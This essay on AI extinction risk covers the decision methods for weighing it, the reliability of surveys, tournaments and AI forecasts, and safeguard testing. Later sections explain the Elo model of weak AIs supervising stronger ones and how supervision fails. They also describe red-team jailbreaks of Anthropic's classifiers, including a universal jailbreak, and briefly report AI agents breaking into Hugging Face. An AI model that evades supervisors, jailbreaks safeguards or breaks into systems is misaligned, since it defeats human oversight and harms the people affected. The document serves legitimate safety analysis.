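Häggström prefers to leave future people out of the argument. The philosopher Nick Bostrom cautiously estimates that 10¹⁶ people may yet live on Earth, and counting them would raise the 8,000 expected deaths to ten billion. Häggström considers this an impractical detour when AI threatens people who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley also think democratic governments can't base policy on the value of future lives, because the argument would justify extreme sacrifices by people living now. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already calls for much more spending on preventing catastrophes.

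The computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept up to a 2% probability of extinction before wanting AI development to stop. He calls this limit his "Faust parameter", and he sets it that high because humanity faces many other dangers, some of which AI might remove. Häggström doesn't give his own limit, but he thinks it is far below the present risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages. He can therefore oppose further development without knowing either number exactly. Someone who shares Aaronson's limit but puts the risk at 0.01% would carry on building. Häggström replies that developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model. This puts the burden of proof on whoever exposes others to the risk, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor put it on whoever wants to restrict AI. Where the burden falls may decide the outcome when nobody can estimate the risk well.

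A risk limit also needs a defined scope. If every new model from every company were allowed a separate 2% risk of extinction, the cumulative chance of extinction would exceed 50% after 35 releases.

Häggström also considers whether consent could settle the matter. If everyone had a veto, no large project could go ahead, but without one, some people would bear a risk they never accepted. He therefore asks for collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. But voters would still want to know roughly how large the risk is, just as the passengers did.

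### What a spending calculation needs

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones works out what an estimate of extinction risk would imply for a national budget. He starts with the value US agencies place on a life when they write safety rules, roughly $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, more than a year's GDP per person.

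Jones assumes a one-time 1% chance, ten years from now, that AI kills everyone. He also assumes that spending could remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. He gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP each year for the ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. For comparison, he estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3%.

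The result changes a great deal with the inputs. It falls to 8.3% of GDP if the risk is 0.5%, and to 5.9% if only a fifth of the risk is removable. Jones doesn't claim to know any of these values, so he ran the model ten million times with inputs drawn at random from ranges he considered reasonable, including a risk between 0% and 2%. The average result was 8.1% of GDP. In about 65% of the runs the best policy was to spend at least 1%, and in 33% it was to spend nothing.

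That average depends on the ranges Jones chose. When he allowed the risk to be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%. His condition for spending nothing is more informative. Spending is worthwhile only if the value of the lives at risk, multiplied by a measure of how effective the spending is, exceeds a threshold. With his standard inputs, which include a 1% risk, the product is about three times the threshold. If the risk were 0.1%, the product would fall below the threshold and the best policy would be to spend nothing. The same would happen if the risk stayed at 1% but spending were only a fifth as effective. With his other inputs unchanged, spending is worthwhile only if the risk exceeds about a third of 1%.

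Someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 20% can agree that the government should spend far more than it does, while someone who puts it at 0.1% can reasonably refuse. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones said that he couldn't give the exact amount, but that it should be at least 1% of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. He added that people don't have to believe the risk is 90% to want action.

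The calculation depends as much on how well safeguards work as on the probability of extinction, and Jones has no evidence on how much risk $310 billion would remove. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to unsupported estimates applies here too. But a government that spends almost nothing also relies on an estimate, either that the risk is very small or that spending wouldn't reduce it.

### Choosing without agreeing on the odds

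Some decision theorists think governments can choose well without settling how likely each danger is. Lempert, who has worked on such methods at the RAND Corporation, calls it "deep uncertainty" when the parties to a decision don't know, or don't agree on, how likely different futures are or what their actions would lead to. Phillips-Robins rejects deep uncertainty as incoherent in practical policymaking, arguing that anyone who acts has judged the odds. That may be true of one person deciding alone, but the members of a parliament may each have a clear estimate without agreeing on one.

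Analysts usually predict the future and then choose the best response to it. Lempert instead starts with a proposed decision and asks which conditions would make it a bad one. The answer often shows that people who disagree about the odds can still agree on what to do.

The choice is easiest when one option dominates another, meaning that it is at least as good whatever the probabilities are, and better for some of them. Suppose the organisation in the example finds a safeguard, Z, that costs the same as X and halves both dangers. Z is better than X unless B is impossible, in which case they are equally good, so the organisation can choose Z over X without estimating any probabilities.

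Options this good are rare. If Z cut each danger by only a fifth, it would still dominate Y, because it would remove twice as much of B and some of A. But it would beat X only if B's chance were above 0.75%, so the organisation would again need a probability. Z also does not dominate X if it costs twice as much, because the organisation could spend the difference on something else. The same problem limits Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to adopt policies that help even if the risk is negligible. Such a policy is better than doing nothing, but it may be worse than another policy that the same money could fund.

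When no option dominates, break-even analysis finds the probability at which two options tie. The choice then depends only on whether the true probability is higher or lower. For X and Y the tie is at 2.5%. If every credible estimate of B lies between 3% and 30%, the organisation should buy Y, even if its experts disagree by a factor of ten. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives a regulatory example in *We simply do not know*. A rule costs $100 million, and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion. Officials should adopt it even if they have no idea where in that range the benefits fall.

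Break-even analysis can't tell the organisation what to buy when the range of estimates includes the break-even point, as it does if estimates of B run from 0.1% to 10% and the break-even point is 2.5%. One old suggestion is to treat all the possibilities as equally likely, but Sunstein rejects this as arbitrary. If every percentage between 0.1% and 10% is equally likely, the average is about 5% and Y is the better purchase. If the logarithm of B is uniformly distributed instead, so that B is as likely to lie between 0.1% and 1% as between 1% and 10%, the average is about 2.1% and X is the better purchase. The organisation doesn't know enough to prefer either assumption.

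It could instead keep the whole range, an approach philosophers call imprecise probabilities. On the simplest rule, it prefers one option to another only if that option does better at every probability in the range. If B is between 1% and 2%, it buys X. This is more honest than inventing a single figure, which would also hide how strong the evidence is. Narayanan and Kapoor note that two forecasts with the same number may call for different policies if only one has good evidence behind it.

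The rule gives no answer when the range is wide, which is when people most want help. Sunstein observes that saying a probability is between 1% and 99% is hardly different from saying nothing about it. Deciding where the range ends also requires a judgement of probability, and an official who wants to be safe may widen the range until it includes almost everything.

### Planning for the worst case

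Under the maximin rule, people ignore probabilities and choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whom Sunstein discusses, illustrates the rule with two offers. One brings either $100 or a bullet, and the other either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If nobody can say how likely the bullet is, it seems sensible to take the second offer.

John Rawls, who made the rule famous in political philosophy, thought it suited only special situations. The person choosing must have no reliable probabilities and must care little about gaining more than the safe option provides, and the other options must have possible outcomes that she could hardly accept. Gardiner bases a precautionary principle on these conditions and applies it to climate change and genetically modified crops.

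AI arguably meets the first and third conditions for using maximin, but the second, that people care little about the gains they would give up, is harder to satisfy. Sunstein points out that eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean losing large gains in money, health and safety. If people cared little about those gains, everyone would already agree to give them up, and maximin would add nothing. He also remarks that the examples defenders of maximin have used, including nuclear power and genetically modified crops, now look badly out of date.

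Under maximin, a decision can also depend entirely on one remote scenario. Suppose a government can eliminate only one of two dangers. One has a 1% chance each year of killing a million people, and the other has a one-in-a-trillion chance of killing all eight billion. The expected harm is 10,000 deaths a year from the first and less than a hundredth of a death from the second, yet under maximin the government should eliminate the second. Gardiner avoids this by counting only realistic threats, but deciding which threats are realistic requires judging how likely they are.

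Maximin has the opposite fault when safeguards reduce a danger without removing it, as most real safeguards do. X and Y both leave A and B possible, so the worst outcome is equally bad whichever one the organisation buys. Under maximin, the two safeguards therefore rank equally, and neither ranks above having no safeguard at all.

Most versions of the precautionary principle call for strong government action against extreme threats, even when nobody knows how likely they are. Phillips-Robins finds the principle too vague to guide policy on such threats, and the problem arises with AI. A government could halt AI development as a precaution against losing control of AI. It could also speed development up as a precaution against a pandemic that AI might help to stop, which is close to Aaronson's reason for accepting a 2% risk. The principle gives no way to choose between these precautions. It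 works better for cheap measures that leave most of AI's benefits in place, such as incident reporting, because little is lost if the threat turns out to be imaginary.

### Options that hold up under many assumptions

Robust decision making, a method that Lempert and others developed at RAND, aims for an option that does tolerably well in many possible futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them. Analysts use computer models to test a proposed plan against many futures. They look for what the futures where it fails have in common, change the plan to handle them, and test it again. *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016) applied the method to the mix of munitions that a military should buy. This problem resembles choosing safeguards, because the buyer has to commit a limited budget before knowing which threats will appear.

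One way to judge an option's robustness is by its largest shortfall, the furthest it can fall behind the best choice for a given future. Suppose the organisation in the example can divide its money between X and Y, and that the effect of each is proportional to the money spent on it. The organisation considers two futures, one in which B has a 0.1% chance each year and one in which the chance is 10%. The table gives figures in percentage points of yearly risk.

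| Spending | Risk removed if B is 0.1% | Risk removed if B is 10% | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on X | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| All on Y | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| A quarter on X, the rest on Y | 0.07 | 0.81 | 0.19 |

The mixture is never the best choice, but it has the smallest worst-case shortfall. The organisation reaches this result without saying which future is more likely.

It still had to choose which futures to consider. If the higher value for B were 3% instead of 10%, the mixture with the smallest shortfall would put about five-sixths of the money on X, so this choice can matter as much as a probability estimate. In an online discussion of *Model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, a defender of these methods agreed that planning for wildly unrealistic cases would be counterproductive and that choosing scenarios takes some judgement.

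The method still helps identify which disagreements matter. Lempert (2014), in *Embedding some benefit-cost concepts into decision support processes with deep uncertainty*, recommends starting from a wide range of ethical and factual views and checking which ones change the ranking of the options. Experts can then stop arguing about the views that don't affect the ranking.

None of these methods helps with a danger that nobody has thought of, because an organisation can't find a break-even probability for it or include it in a set of futures. This is a reason to keep some money for general measures such as incident response, which may be useful whatever goes wrong. But deciding how much to keep requires the organisation to guess how many dangers it has missed.

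### When a better estimate is worth paying for

An organisation that can't tell whether B is above or below 2.5% could pay for research to find out. Decision theorists measure the value of information by how much having it before choosing would improve the choice on average, so an answer that couldn't change the organisation's choice has no value for that decision.

Suppose the organisation thinks B is equally likely to have a yearly chance of 0.1% or 10%. Without research it should buy Y, which removes about 0.5 points of risk on average. If research first showed which figure was right, it would buy X in the low case and Y in the high case, removing an average of 0.625 points. The research is therefore worth about 0.12 points of yearly risk. If each danger would kill a million people, that is 1,200 fewer expected deaths a year, which would justify a large research budget. But if the organisation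 is unsure whether the chance is 3% or 10%, it should buy Y either way. Learning that it is 3% might cut the organisation's estimate of B by more than half, but would not change what it should buy.

Research also takes time. Until 2023, the US government's guidance on regulatory analysis told agencies to consider postponing a decision when they lacked data, but warned that delay also has costs. Sunstein adds that an agency without enough data to make a decision usually also lacks the data to estimate the costs of waiting.

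The research must also be able to produce an answer. Narayanan and Kapoor think that little evidence could change anyone's p(doom). If they are right, a study that only collects more p(doom) figures has little value, even though the stakes are enormous. Narrower questions are more promising. For example, a trial of whether AI helps novices grow a dangerous virus could change how a government divides its money between DNA screening and model filters.

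The Manhattan Project's calculations of whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere were worth making for the same reason. They took a few physicists' time, and a different answer could have stopped the first bomb test. Even so, Häggström notes that the physicists' report ended by calling further work "highly desirable". The report is dated 1946, after the test in July 1945.

### Why a single p(doom) is rarely the number needed

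To divide money between dangers, an organisation needs to know how likely they are relative to each other, but only well enough to tell which side of the break-even point that ratio falls on. P(doom) hides the ratio because it adds all the dangers together. Two officials might both put p(doom) at 10%, but one thinks that nine-tenths of the risk comes from AI systems escaping control and a tenth from engineered pandemics, while the other thinks the reverse. If the safeguards against each danger are equally effective and cost the same, the two officials will want to fund different ones. A third official with a p(doom) of 1%, who divides the risk as the first does, will agree with the first about which to fund.

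Many safeguards also prevent harms that p(doom) leaves out. A filter that stops an attack from killing 50,000 people may be well worth its price even if it doesn't change the chance of extinction.

The size of the total safety budget depends on the absolute risk, although Jones's model suggests that a rough estimate is often enough. But the model requires an estimate of the risk that would exist if nobody spent anything to reduce it. A forecaster's p(doom), like an estimate of asteroid risk, may be low only because she expects people to prevent the disaster.

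The total risk matters most in a decision about AI development as a whole, such as whether to halt it. Aaronson's 2% is a limit on that total, so a risk of 0.1% would lead to a different answer than a risk of 10%. An official would also need to estimate how much of the risk a halt would remove, and how much risk humanity would still face from the dangers that Aaronson hopes AI will solve.

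## How reliable estimates of AI extinction are

Published estimates of the probability that AI causes human extinction fall on both sides of a limit like Aaronson's 2%. They come from surveys of AI researchers, forecasting panels, and calculations that multiply the probabilities of the steps leading to extinction. Since September 2026, a set of AI models has also produced new estimates every week. Nobody can check these estimates against an actual extinction, so an official who wants to apply such a limit can only judge them by how they were produced and by how well the same people and methods have done on questions whose answers are now known.

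### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 but published them in September 2026, so respondents answered before the events that now dominate the debate. In the main question, AI Impacts asks for the probability that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (wording from the 2023 round, quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a median answer of 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and a mean of 18.3%. According to Hanania, the lower quartile was 1% and the upper quartile 25%, so the middle half of the answers spans a factor of 25.

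This 10% comes from a survey question that sets no deadline and also covers outcomes in which people survive under the control of machines. Hubinger's figure was for everyone dying within a decade.

AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 people who had published at one of six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after it removed those it had invited by mistake. Roughly 760 of them, half of those who answered the question, gave the worst outcomes at least a 10% chance. They make up less than 4% of the people invited. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the typical researcher gives a lower figure than the survey suggests. The typical figure could also be higher, because AI Impacts thinks its sample contains too few staff from the leading AI companies, which now publish less. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader complains that people underrate its method because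 of misunderstandings, but the views of the 90% who did not reply remain unknown.

The wording of a question can also change the result. Respondents gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but an even chance of taking over every occupation only by 2098. Machines that met the first description could presumably do every job, and AI Impacts doesn't know why the two dates are 56 years apart. Answers about extinction seem steadier. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Still, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that experts have no track record of predicting when human-level AI will arrive, so nobody knows how to correct their answers.

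The choice of respondents matters more. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the median audience member put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment between 40% and 60%. These people had chosen to attend, and their version of the question was about "unimpeded" AI development. Portfolio also describes a study in which only 3% of more than 4,000 AI researchers named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. The findings are compatible, since a person can think extinction has a 10% chance and still worry more about something that is happening now.

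Some alarming survey figures concern disasters much smaller than extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a panel of 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if nothing changed. But a loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, so a severe cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone.

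### Forecasting panels

A forecasting panel gives people more time than a survey does, and more reason to be careful. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the months-long tournament that Narayanan and Kapoor criticise, with 169 participants. Some were experts on particular risks, and others were "superforecasters", who had a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to two years. They worked through four stages of discussion, and those who persuaded others earned money.

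Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports on a tournament in which the median expert gave human extinction from any cause a 6% chance by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. The superforecasters' median for extinction by AI was 0.38%, while IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* presents the experts' median, near 3%, as the tournament's figure. A reader who sees only one of these medians could easily mistake it for the tournament's overall result.

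Participants in the tournament argued for four months, but few changed their minds. One participant blamed the format, because he had never known anyone to change their views in a comment thread. A reader noticed that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. About 42% of the experts had also attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that takes extinction risks seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. This suggests that the estimates partly reflected a general sense of how dangerous the world is, rather than knowledge of AI.

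*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a later, smaller project by the institute, with 22 participants. Molly Hickman, who defended probabilities against Narayanan and Kapoor, is a co-author, as is Tetlock. The worried half of the participants gave an AI-caused existential catastrophe a 20% chance by 2100, and the sceptical half gave it 0.12%. The participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. On average, the answer to one of the best questions they found would close only about a twentieth of the gap between the two groups.

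So the two camps were waiting for different evidence. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would do humanity severe harm, which included outcomes other than extinction, and the worried group gave 40%. The sceptics mostly doubted that it could happen so soon. One reader of the earlier tournament attributed the dispute to method, because some forecasters start from how often past predictions of upheaval came true and others start from an argument about how AI in particular would behave.

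The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 short-range questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts scored about equally well on them, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Both groups underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts 8.6%. AI systems reached it in July 2025.

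A tie between the groups gives an official no reason to prefer one group's extinction figure to the other's. Asking more short-range questions might not break the tie. The tournament's most and least worried participants largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators while disagreeing about extinction, and accuracy scores can't distinguish between people who make the same predictions. The other evidence is mixed. Forecasters who were good at predicting other participants' answers tended to give lower risks, but one reader noted that Samotsvety, a forecasting group with an excellent record, gives higher figures than the average superforecaster. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) reports that a panel of nine expert forecasters put the chance of AI killing most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5%.

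The underestimates of AI progress matter because forecasters think faster progress is more dangerous. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of experts, which Narayanan advises, about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's estimate for 2100 as 2% if AI improves slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it improves rapidly. If experts still tend to expect too little progress, their overall estimate is probably too low by their own reasoning. Correcting for this would raise it about fivefold at most, far less than the gap between the two camps in the disagreement study.

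### Multiplying along a chain

A forecaster can estimate the probability of human extinction from AI in steps. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, name four things that could save humanity. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or governments might ban the research. If neither happens, powerful AI might have goals that leave people alone, or people might reliably detect and disable any AI whose goals do not. Humanity perishes only if all four fail, so the forecaster estimates the chance that the first fails, then the chance that each later one fails given that those before it have, and multiplies the four numbers.

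Someone who gives each of the four safeguards a 50% chance of holding gets an extinction risk of 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. At 90% each, the risk is 0.01%, and at 10% each, it is 66%. A ninefold difference in each safeguard's chance of failing therefore changes the risk by a factor of 6,561. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty about the steps makes the total very uncertain, but they still think the risk is at least 5%. To get it down to 5%, someone who is 80% sure that extremely powerful AI will never arrive must be 75% sure that people would survive it if it did.

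That is a useful challenge to anyone who calls the risk negligible, but it depends more on the paper's arguments against each safeguard than on the multiplication. Cappelen and colleagues conclude from those arguments that 90% would be too confident. Their figure also covers a few thousand years and includes the near-extinction of humanity and the loss of people's power to make meaningful choices.

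The steps are hard to estimate separately because they have common causes. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to handle, and that each of four safeguards has a 90% chance of holding if it is easy and 10% if it is hard. Each safeguard then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the four chances of failure as if they were independent gives a 6.25% chance that all of them fail. The correct figure is about 33%, the average of 0.01% in the easy case and 66% in the hard case. To get this by multiplying, the forecaster would have to give the second safeguard only an 18% chance of holding once the first had failed, the third 11% and the fourth 10%. Cappelen and colleagues ask for these conditional probabilities, so their formula is sound, but using it requires large adjustments that few people could make by intuition. They also acknowledge that an AI in conflict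 with humanity would be harder both to align and to oversee.

The 33% is also an average over the two worlds the forecaster has in mind. Nearly all of it comes from the hard one, so it describes neither. *Dissolving AI Risk*, an essay Froolow posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022, makes this point about a six-step argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. When Froolow carried the uncertainty in each step through the whole calculation, most of the resulting risks were well below the average, because a minority of very dangerous combinations had pulled it up. The average is still the right number for calculating expected harm. But an official who knew which kind of world she was in would act very differently in each, so research that distinguishes them is more useful than a more precise average.

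A chain of multiplied probabilities can also be wrong because it omits something, and the direction of the error depends on which probabilities are multiplied. Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of the conditions for one route to catastrophe, so his total is too low if he omits other routes. Cappelen and colleagues multiply the probabilities that each safeguard fails, so their total is too high if they omit a safeguard. For example, adding a fifth safeguard with a 50% chance of holding would halve their 6.25% estimate.

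### The Compton constant

The highest well-known estimate from a calculation comes from Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, who puts the probability that humanity loses control of a superintelligent AI above 90% if companies race to build one. He calls this probability the Compton constant, after Arthur Compton, one of the physicists who worried that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

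The calculation comes from *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Tegmark and three co-authors. The paper studies a plan in which a trusted, weaker AI supervises an untrusted, stronger one. It models this as a contest and rates both AIs on the Elo scale used in chess. If the supervisor is *d* points weaker, its chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)), so a supervisor 400 points behind wins about one contest in eleven.

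"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" tested language models on four games that stand in for supervision, including a debate and a search for sabotage hidden in computer code, and measured how skill at each game rose with general ability. It then modelled a chain of supervision in which each trusted AI checks a slightly stronger one, which becomes the next supervisor. When the strongest AI was 400 points above the weakest in general ability, the chain succeeded 52% of the time in the debate game and between 9% and 14% of the time in the other three.

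These measurements make the estimate better than a bare guess, since anyone can repeat the games with newer models. But reaching a 90% chance of losing control requires further assumptions. The most important is the size of the gap between the supervisor and the system. In a single contest, a supervisor 200 points behind wins about 24% of the time, so a slower race that narrowed the gap could improve the odds considerably. Tegmark also has to assume that performance in text games predicts how well people could supervise a real superintelligence, and that one failure would be final. If supervisors had ten independent chances to catch a dangerous system, each with a one-in-eleven chance of success, they would catch it about 61% of the time, though the system might also get many chances to escape. Losing control of an AI could lead to extinction, but would not necessarily do so.

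### What a large revision shows

David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has a much higher opinion of the same plan for supervision. In January 2026 he cut his estimate of extinction by AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress in alignment research. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that he found current models better aligned than he had expected.

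Forecasters should change their estimates when the evidence is strong enough, so even a change this large doesn't by itself support critics of p(doom) who might say the first number meant nothing. By Bayes' rule, Dalrymple's change requires evidence that is about 8 to 19 times as likely in a world where people survive as in one where AI kills them.

Whether well-behaved models are evidence of that strength depends on when one expects serious problems to appear. Alignment researchers once feared that they would have to solve the whole problem at the first attempt, with systems that had no grasp of human values. Compared with that, models that absorb human values from text, and that researchers can correct from one version to the next, are very good news. But Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, says researchers are still doing it "on easy mode" because their models aren't really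 superhuman yet. Hubinger and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research also expect the hardest problems to come later. If they are right, today's models would behave well whether or not AI eventually caused extinction, so their good behaviour should hardly change the estimate.

Dalrymple's revision shows that he responds to evidence, but also that little besides his own judgement constrains his estimate. Another well-informed person could see the same models and stay at 45%. Six months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Someone could count that as evidence in the other direction, but there is no rule for how much it should change the estimate.

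The revision matters less for policy than its size suggests, because Dalrymple's old and new estimates are both above Jones's break-even risk (about a third of 1% with his standard inputs) and Aaronson's limit (2%). Transformer similarly notes that a one-in-twenty chance of extinction could still make AI the biggest threat humanity faces.

### Forecasts by AI models

On 11 September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the *Automated AI Risk Outlook* (AIRO), which uses AI models as forecasters. Each week, every model searches the web, reads sources and submits probabilities with a short rationale (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026). AIRO launched with four models: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. The headline figure is the median of their answers.

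Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the first results. The models' estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity were 0.01% within a year, 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The institute's human experts had answered 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100 to a similar question. The models' estimate for a catastrophe from any cause was 8.5% by 2050. Harford, writing less than two weeks after the launch, reports the 2050 figure for AI as less than 5%, perhaps because he saw a later run.

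The institute takes these numbers seriously mainly because, by July 2026, an AI model had matched superforecasters on the institute's own test of forecasting skill. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to human track records applies here too, since a good score on ordinary events is almost no evidence of skill with very rare ones. The four models' estimates are also not independent, because two companies built all four models and trained them on much of the same text. Even so, their estimates for 2050 range from 1.5% to 7.5%.

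Models may also repeat numbers from their training text. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. Hinton and many others have also quoted 10% in public, and the training text very likely includes some of those statements. If so, the models' agreement is closer to one repeated opinion than to 241 independent estimates.

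AIRO's best feature, which Harford noticed, is that it also forecasts smaller disasters that people can observe. These include cyberattacks, epidemics and incidents with misaligned AI, with thresholds that count illness and financial loss as well as deaths. Within a few years, people will be able to check whether these forecasts were accurate.

Accurate predictions of smaller AI disasters would support the models' estimates for larger ones only if we knew how much rarer larger disasters are. Suppose the models are right that the chance of an AI disaster with at least a thousand deaths is 10% each year. If such disasters become ten times rarer whenever the death toll grows tenfold, the yearly chance of one that kills a tenth of humanity is about 1 in 8 million. If they become only about three times rarer with each tenfold increase, it is about 1 in 9,000. Both patterns fit the record of small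 disasters until there are enough of them to show how quickly frequency falls with size.

The same physics governs large and small asteroid impacts, but large and small AI disasters may work differently. The institute's human panel gave a 62% chance to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. Panel members most often expected it to come from errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks. A good record of forecasting power cuts would be little evidence that someone can predict whether an AI could seize control and keep it. AIRO's forecasts of misalignment incidents are more relevant, because a large loss of control would probably follow smaller ones. But a forecaster could be right about every small incident and still not know whether people would contain the next one.

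### What the numbers can decide

The main group estimates look less contradictory once the events and deadlines stand next to them.

| Group | Event | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | extinction or severe disempowerment | none | 10% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | extinction by AI | 2100 | about 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | extinction by AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
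| Disagreement study, worried group | existential catastrophe from AI | 2100 | 20% |
| Disagreement study, sceptical group | existential catastrophe from AI | 2100 | 0.12% |
| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | AI kills a tenth of humanity | 2100 | 5% |
| AIRO's models, September 2026 | AI kills a tenth of humanity | 2100 | 12.3% |

Even the sceptics' estimates are high by the standards people apply to other dangers. In a population of eight billion, a 0.38% chance of extinction means about 30 million expected deaths. One of the eleven sceptics in the disagreement study, commenting on Astral Codex Ten, said his group broadly agreed that a risk of 0.1% to 1% was "frighteningly high". It is therefore hard to argue that informed people consider the danger negligible. They could all be wrong, but an official deciding whether to look into the matter at all has good reason to consider their views.

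That argument has a serious weakness, which is that the estimates may depend on the format of the question. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, people who answered in odds, such as one in a million, estimated extinction risk six orders of magnitude lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, thought the effect was probably weaker in the tournament itself, because most of the experts already had considered views and the superforecasters were more used to thinking about probability. That is plausible, but even an effect a thousand times weaker would change the estimates by a factor of a thousand. The format may therefore account for part of the gap between 0.38% and zero, and repeating the experiment with experts would help test this.

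The estimates are much less useful for setting a budget. At a 1% risk, the optimal spending in Jones's model is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, spread evenly up to 2100, gives a ten-year risk of about 0.05%, and the optimal spending falls to zero. Both figures come from groups with some claim to authority. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) also found a wide range, with comparable past cases putting the risk of extinction by 2070 anywhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6.

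These estimates are the wrong kind of number for deciding whether to release a particular model. They cover every AI system that anyone might build over decades or centuries, and no one has a way to work out one model's share. If a company doubled the effort it takes to break through its safeguards, none of these forecasters would have a reason to change their answer. Experts can estimate narrower things, such as how often an attacker would get past one barrier, and the company can collect its own evidence about those.

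## What a safeguard test shows about catastrophic risk

A company testing a single safeguard first has to decide what counts as a failure. A filter against help with chemical or biological weapons is meant to prevent attacks, but testers cannot stage attacks to see how many it stops. Instead, they write a short list of questions that the model should never answer, recruit people to try to get answers, and record how often those people succeed and how long it takes them. A technique that gets past a model's safeguards is called a jailbreak. Testers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on most or all of the forbidden questions, because someone planning an attack would need help with many steps.

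### One filter, broken and repaired

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a filter of this kind and two attempts to break it. The filter consists of classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's replies against written rules. The rules allow recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. Anthropic wrote ten forbidden questions and offered outside testers up to $15,000 for one jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded.

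A filter that refused every request would also pass this test, so Anthropic had to measure how often the filter refused harmless requests and how much computing power it used. The prototype refused too many harmless questions and needed a lot of computing power. Anthropic built a version that needed less and tested it on 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts. The filter reduced the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. It also increased refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computing power needed by 23.7%.

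In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to make a filtered model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. The test conditions made this easier than a real attack would be. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the filter unchanged all week, though it could normally investigate users who kept setting it off and fix the weakness they had found.

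The company then rebuilt the filter, and about a year of testing and repair made it both stronger and cheaper to run. The new version reads each reply together with the request that prompted it. A first check of the model's internal activity uses little computing power and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that testers made 198,000 attempts on the filter over 1,700 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. The filter refuses 0.05% of harmless requests and adds about 1% to computing costs.

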